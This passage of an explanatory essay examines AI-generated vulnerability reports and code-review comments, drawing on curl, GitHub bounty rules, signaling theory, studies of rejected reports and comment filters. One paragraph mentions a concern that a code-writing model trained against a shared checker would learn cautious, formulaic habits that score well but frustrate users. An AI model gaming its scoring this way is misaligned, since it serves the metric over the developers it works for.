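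Security reporters sometimes have the relevant rules and don't apply them. In May 2026, GitHub said it frequently received reports that were "well-written and technically accurate" but misunderstood what it was responsible for protecting. For example, a report might correctly point out that a malicious project can run code on the computer of someone who downloads it and checks it out. Git works this way by design, and GitHub expects users to decide which projects they trust. GitHub also publishes a list of findings it won't accept, which a reporter could give to a model before starting.

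*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports filed in 101 open source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and identified AI involvement in 3,000. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected, 25% described expected behavior and 23% were out of scope, with some overlap. People who report bugs without AI evidently misunderstand projects too, since the AI-involved reports differed most clearly from other rejected reports in other ways. They more often contained incorrect claims or described failures that the maintainers couldn't reproduce.

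### When a polished report stops being a signal

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a qualification can help employers identify capable applicants even if it teaches nothing useful. Employers can't directly see how capable an applicant is. If capable people find the qualification easier to get, they may be the only ones who find it worth the effort. If it is equally hard for everyone, either everyone gets it or nobody does, and employers can't use it to tell applicants apart.

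A detailed vulnerability report used to work in a similar way. Suppose a reporter thinks the attention from such a report is worth five hours of work. Writing it takes three hours if they have found a real vulnerability, and ten if they have to make a weak finding look convincing. Only someone with a real vulnerability will bother, so the maintainer can take the detail as a sign that the vulnerability is real. If AI cuts both times to five minutes, people with weak findings will send detailed reports too. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that good writing often used to accompany careful analysis, but that inexperienced or malicious people can now produce the expected format.

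The bug reports that Liu, Lyu and colleagues studied partly support this argument. They rated 51% of the reports involving AI as highly complete, compared with 34% of the others. But among reports from the same project and quarter, maintainers confirmed both groups at about the same rate. AI help with writing had no clear association with whether a report was valid, while AI help with reproducing the bug was associated with about twice the odds of validity. Completeness was still informative. Across all reports with a clear verdict, 60% of the highly complete ones were valid, compared with 38% of the least complete.

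The argument also shows which kinds of evidence should still help a maintainer. The table gives rough costs for a reporter who uses AI.

| What the reporter supplies | Real vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Invented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, polished report | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes |
| A script that triggers the bug | Often minutes | Often minutes | Impossible without faking it |
| A working attack on the real software | Hours or more | Impossible without faking it | Impossible without faking it |

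A script that reproduces a bug shows that the bug is real, but not that it is a vulnerability. OSS Scanner's findings came with reproducers, and most were still "just bugs".

Spence's argument doesn't depend on dishonesty or cash. Curl's experience suggests that cash matters less than one might expect. On February 12, 2026, less than two weeks after the bounties ended, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, but he couldn't tell whether this was temporary, because curl had changed platforms at the same time. But by April, he was seeing more reports than in 2025. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also notes that the number of reports didn't fall after the payments stopped.

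Reporters can still earn public credit for a vulnerability, so this doesn't rule out incentives altogether. But people who weren't competing for bounties also produced many minor findings. In June, Stenberg described a week that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent on curl's code, in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer listed 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. Reports from OSS Scanner, which the maintainers had invited, included a higher share of "just bugs" than ordinary reports did. Payment per report can't explain either result, although AI companies do gain publicity from finding vulnerabilities.

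### More common, or only more visible?

curl almost certainly received reports of real but harmless bugs more often in 2026 than in 2025. They made up about 43% of its ordinary vulnerability reports in 2026, when reports arrived about twice as often as the year before. To have been as frequent in 2025, they would have had to make up at least 86% of that year's reports, which is hard to believe because many of those reports described flaws that didn't exist.

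Correct but useless reports also became more visible once the fabricated ones had mostly stopped. That alone may explain why a growing share of CodeRabbit's rejected comments were valid but unwanted.

The larger sample doesn't show how widespread the increase is. Among AI-involved reports with a clear verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, but "valid" means that maintainers confirmed the bug, whether or not they found the report useful. The total number of bug reports also stayed fairly stable while the AI-involved share rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so most of these projects may not have had a surge in reports like curl's.

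More accurate models probably contributed to the increase at curl by finding more real defects. In code that people have tested for decades, most of the remaining defects are likely to be small, though a better model also finds the occasional serious one. This differs from the factuality-training experiments, where models became more accurate partly by adding safe material.

### Training a reviewer to leave things out

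OpenAI uses different models to check code during training and to review it for people. During training, an automated checker scores the code a model writes. Trębacz and colleagues accept that this checker will be oversensitive, because its job is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no developer has to read its output. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer the author's intent. A reviewer for real projects has to work with incomplete instructions and changing conventions, and people will stop using it if it wastes their time.

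They therefore trained the reviewer separately and put precision ahead of recall. They also worried that using one model for both jobs would teach the code-writing model overly cautious or formulaic habits that scored well but frustrated users. The design is sensible, but they don't report a comparison with a shared model, so we don't know how much separating the two helped.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of the reviewer's own training. When people evaluated the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open source projects, they found fewer incorrect or unimportant ones than among GPT-5's comments. The newer GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, so a better model can reduce noise without missing more bugs.

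The main risk of having a reviewer report fewer problems is that it will withhold a rare but serious warning. A reviewer told to report only problems that are both critical and certain would leave out the uncertain warning in the earlier worked example, even though that warning was worth showing under OpenAI's formula. The threshold for reporting a problem should depend on the stakes and be much lower for lost data than for untidy code.

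A reviewer can have an excellent acceptance rate and still miss serious bugs, because nobody sees the comments it withholds. To test for missed bugs, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that earlier reviews had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe ones, even with a small computing budget, but they point out that this test includes only known problems. A team could also have an experienced developer read a random sample of the withheld comments each month.

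### Predicting which comments developers will reject

Another approach is to filter the reviewer's comments without changing the reviewer. Lin and colleagues trained small language models on about 30,800 CodeRabbit comments to predict which ones developers would reject, then tested the models on 297 other comments. The best model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was given the comment and the code change. It had a precision of 68%, a recall of 87% and an F1 score of 76%.

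That is less impressive than it sounds. Developers rejected 56% of comments in the full collection. At that rate, a filter that flags every comment has a precision of 56%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 72%. The table shows what the trained filter would do to 100 comments at the same rate.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments developers would reject | 56 | 49 | 7 |
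| Comments they would accept or discuss | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 28 |

Developers would have far less to read, and three-quarters of it would be welcome instead of less than half. But they would lose about half of the comments they would have accepted or discussed. If each of the 49 unwelcome comments takes five minutes to dismiss, removing them saves 245 minutes, which is less than the 280 minutes that the single comment about the double charge was worth in the earlier example.

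Larger models did worse than the small ones when Lin and colleagues simply asked them for a prediction. GPT-5.1 scored between 6% and 24%, although it classified developers' replies fairly well. This difference fits the missing-context explanation, because a reply often contains the fact that made the comment useless. The small models presumably learned which kinds of comment developers tend to reject.

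A filter that learns from which comments developers accept can also favor easy suggestions. Developers accepted 15 of the 21 comments on naming, layout and tests, but only 36% of those on functional defects. Twenty-one comments are too few to establish a pattern, but a team could still reduce the risk by never filtering comments about lost data, payments or security, and by collapsing other doubtful comments instead of deleting them.

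### Rules for people who send reports

Projects can also make reporters do more of the checking. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of the security impact. It also told reporters to check its list of ineligible findings and validate their tools' output. A report that leads to a fix but shows no significant security impact now earns branded merchandise instead of money.

GitHub (2026) tightened the program again in July. The public program now pays $250 for a low-severity finding and $10,000 for a critical one. Researchers with a good record can join an invitation-only program that pays from $1,000 to more than $30,000. Newcomers can submit up to four reports before they need a sufficient Signal score, which the bounty platform HackerOne calculates from a researcher's record. GitHub's principle is that "you don't earn more by submitting more", but volume still has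 some value because seven low-severity findings are enough to qualify for the higher rates. Neither announcement gives results, so it is unclear how much the changes have reduced useless reports.

CNCF tells reporters to have their tools read the project's threat model and to test a full attack on the real software, and asks them to propose a fix. In a guide to writing reports, Stenberg explains that maintainers need a reproducer anyway, so a reporter who leaves it out passes the work on to them. He finds even an imperfect patch helpful. He also wants a human to write a short opening paragraph, partly because a reporter who can't write one may not understand the flaw.

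Liu, Lyu and colleagues tried similar rules on 53 reports of their own. They reran each reproducer on the latest version, had colleagues check how the software was supposed to behave, and took responsibility for answering questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports, rejected two and hadn't given a clear verdict on the rest. The confirmation rate among decided cases was 95%, compared with about 45% in the main collection.

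The rules probably explain only part of the result. All 53 bugs came from fuzzing, in which a program feeds unusual inputs to another program until it fails. Even without these rules, maintainers confirmed 73% of the decided fuzzing reports in the main collection. One of the two rejected reports was also correct but useless, because it described a weakness that the maintainers didn't think was worth fixing.

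Requiring reporters to include a reproducer helps only if it works. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (24%) that reporters had explicitly made with AI, compared with 5% of the others. The AI sample is small, but it suggests that reporters should run a reproducer before they send it.

Curl's decision to handle its less serious reports in public should also reduce duplicates, because reporters can see what others have already found. Stenberg acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws that curl discusses in public.

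### Who bears the cost of stricter rules

Strict rules also burden people with valuable findings. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. Triagers closed the reports without a reward because GitGuardian hadn't shown that the keys could do harm. The company could only have shown this by using the keys, which would have been an attack.

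Oyama and colleagues built an economic model of this problem in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The company pays a researcher who finds one first and suffers a breach if an attacker does. Stricter rules raise researchers' costs, so some leave. Attackers' costs don't change because they never submit reports. The company then has fewer reports to handle but more breaches. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The costs below are in the model's own units.

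| Burden of handling reports | Company's cost, looser rules | Company's cost, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

Stricter rules start to save the company money at a burden of about 0.21. This break-even point is higher for companies that would lose more from a breach. A platform might not notice the harm, because the researchers who remain face less competition and each succeeds more often.

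The model's numbers are illustrative. It includes no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main intended benefit of the rules. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, which they often don't. It therefore shows a real drawback of strict rules, but not that the drawback usually outweighs the benefit.

A deposit can be a more selective barrier. Cantina, another bounty platform, keeps a reporter's deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, but refunds it after an honest mistake. If the deposit is $100, someone whose reports count as spam 2% of the time loses an average of $2 per report, while someone at 80% loses $80. This meets Spence's condition, because the signal costs careless reporters more. It would do little to stop people from honestly reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, since they get their money back. A deposit can also exclude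 researchers who don't have the money or a suitable bank account.

Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that companies can apply to their own records. A rule has helped if it saved more in handling costs and bounties than the cost of one breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a company saves $200,000 a year, a breach costs $80,000, and it receives two fewer valid severe reports. It can have lost at most $160,000, so the rule paid off. If it receives three fewer, the possible loss is $240,000 and the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not have found all three flaws.
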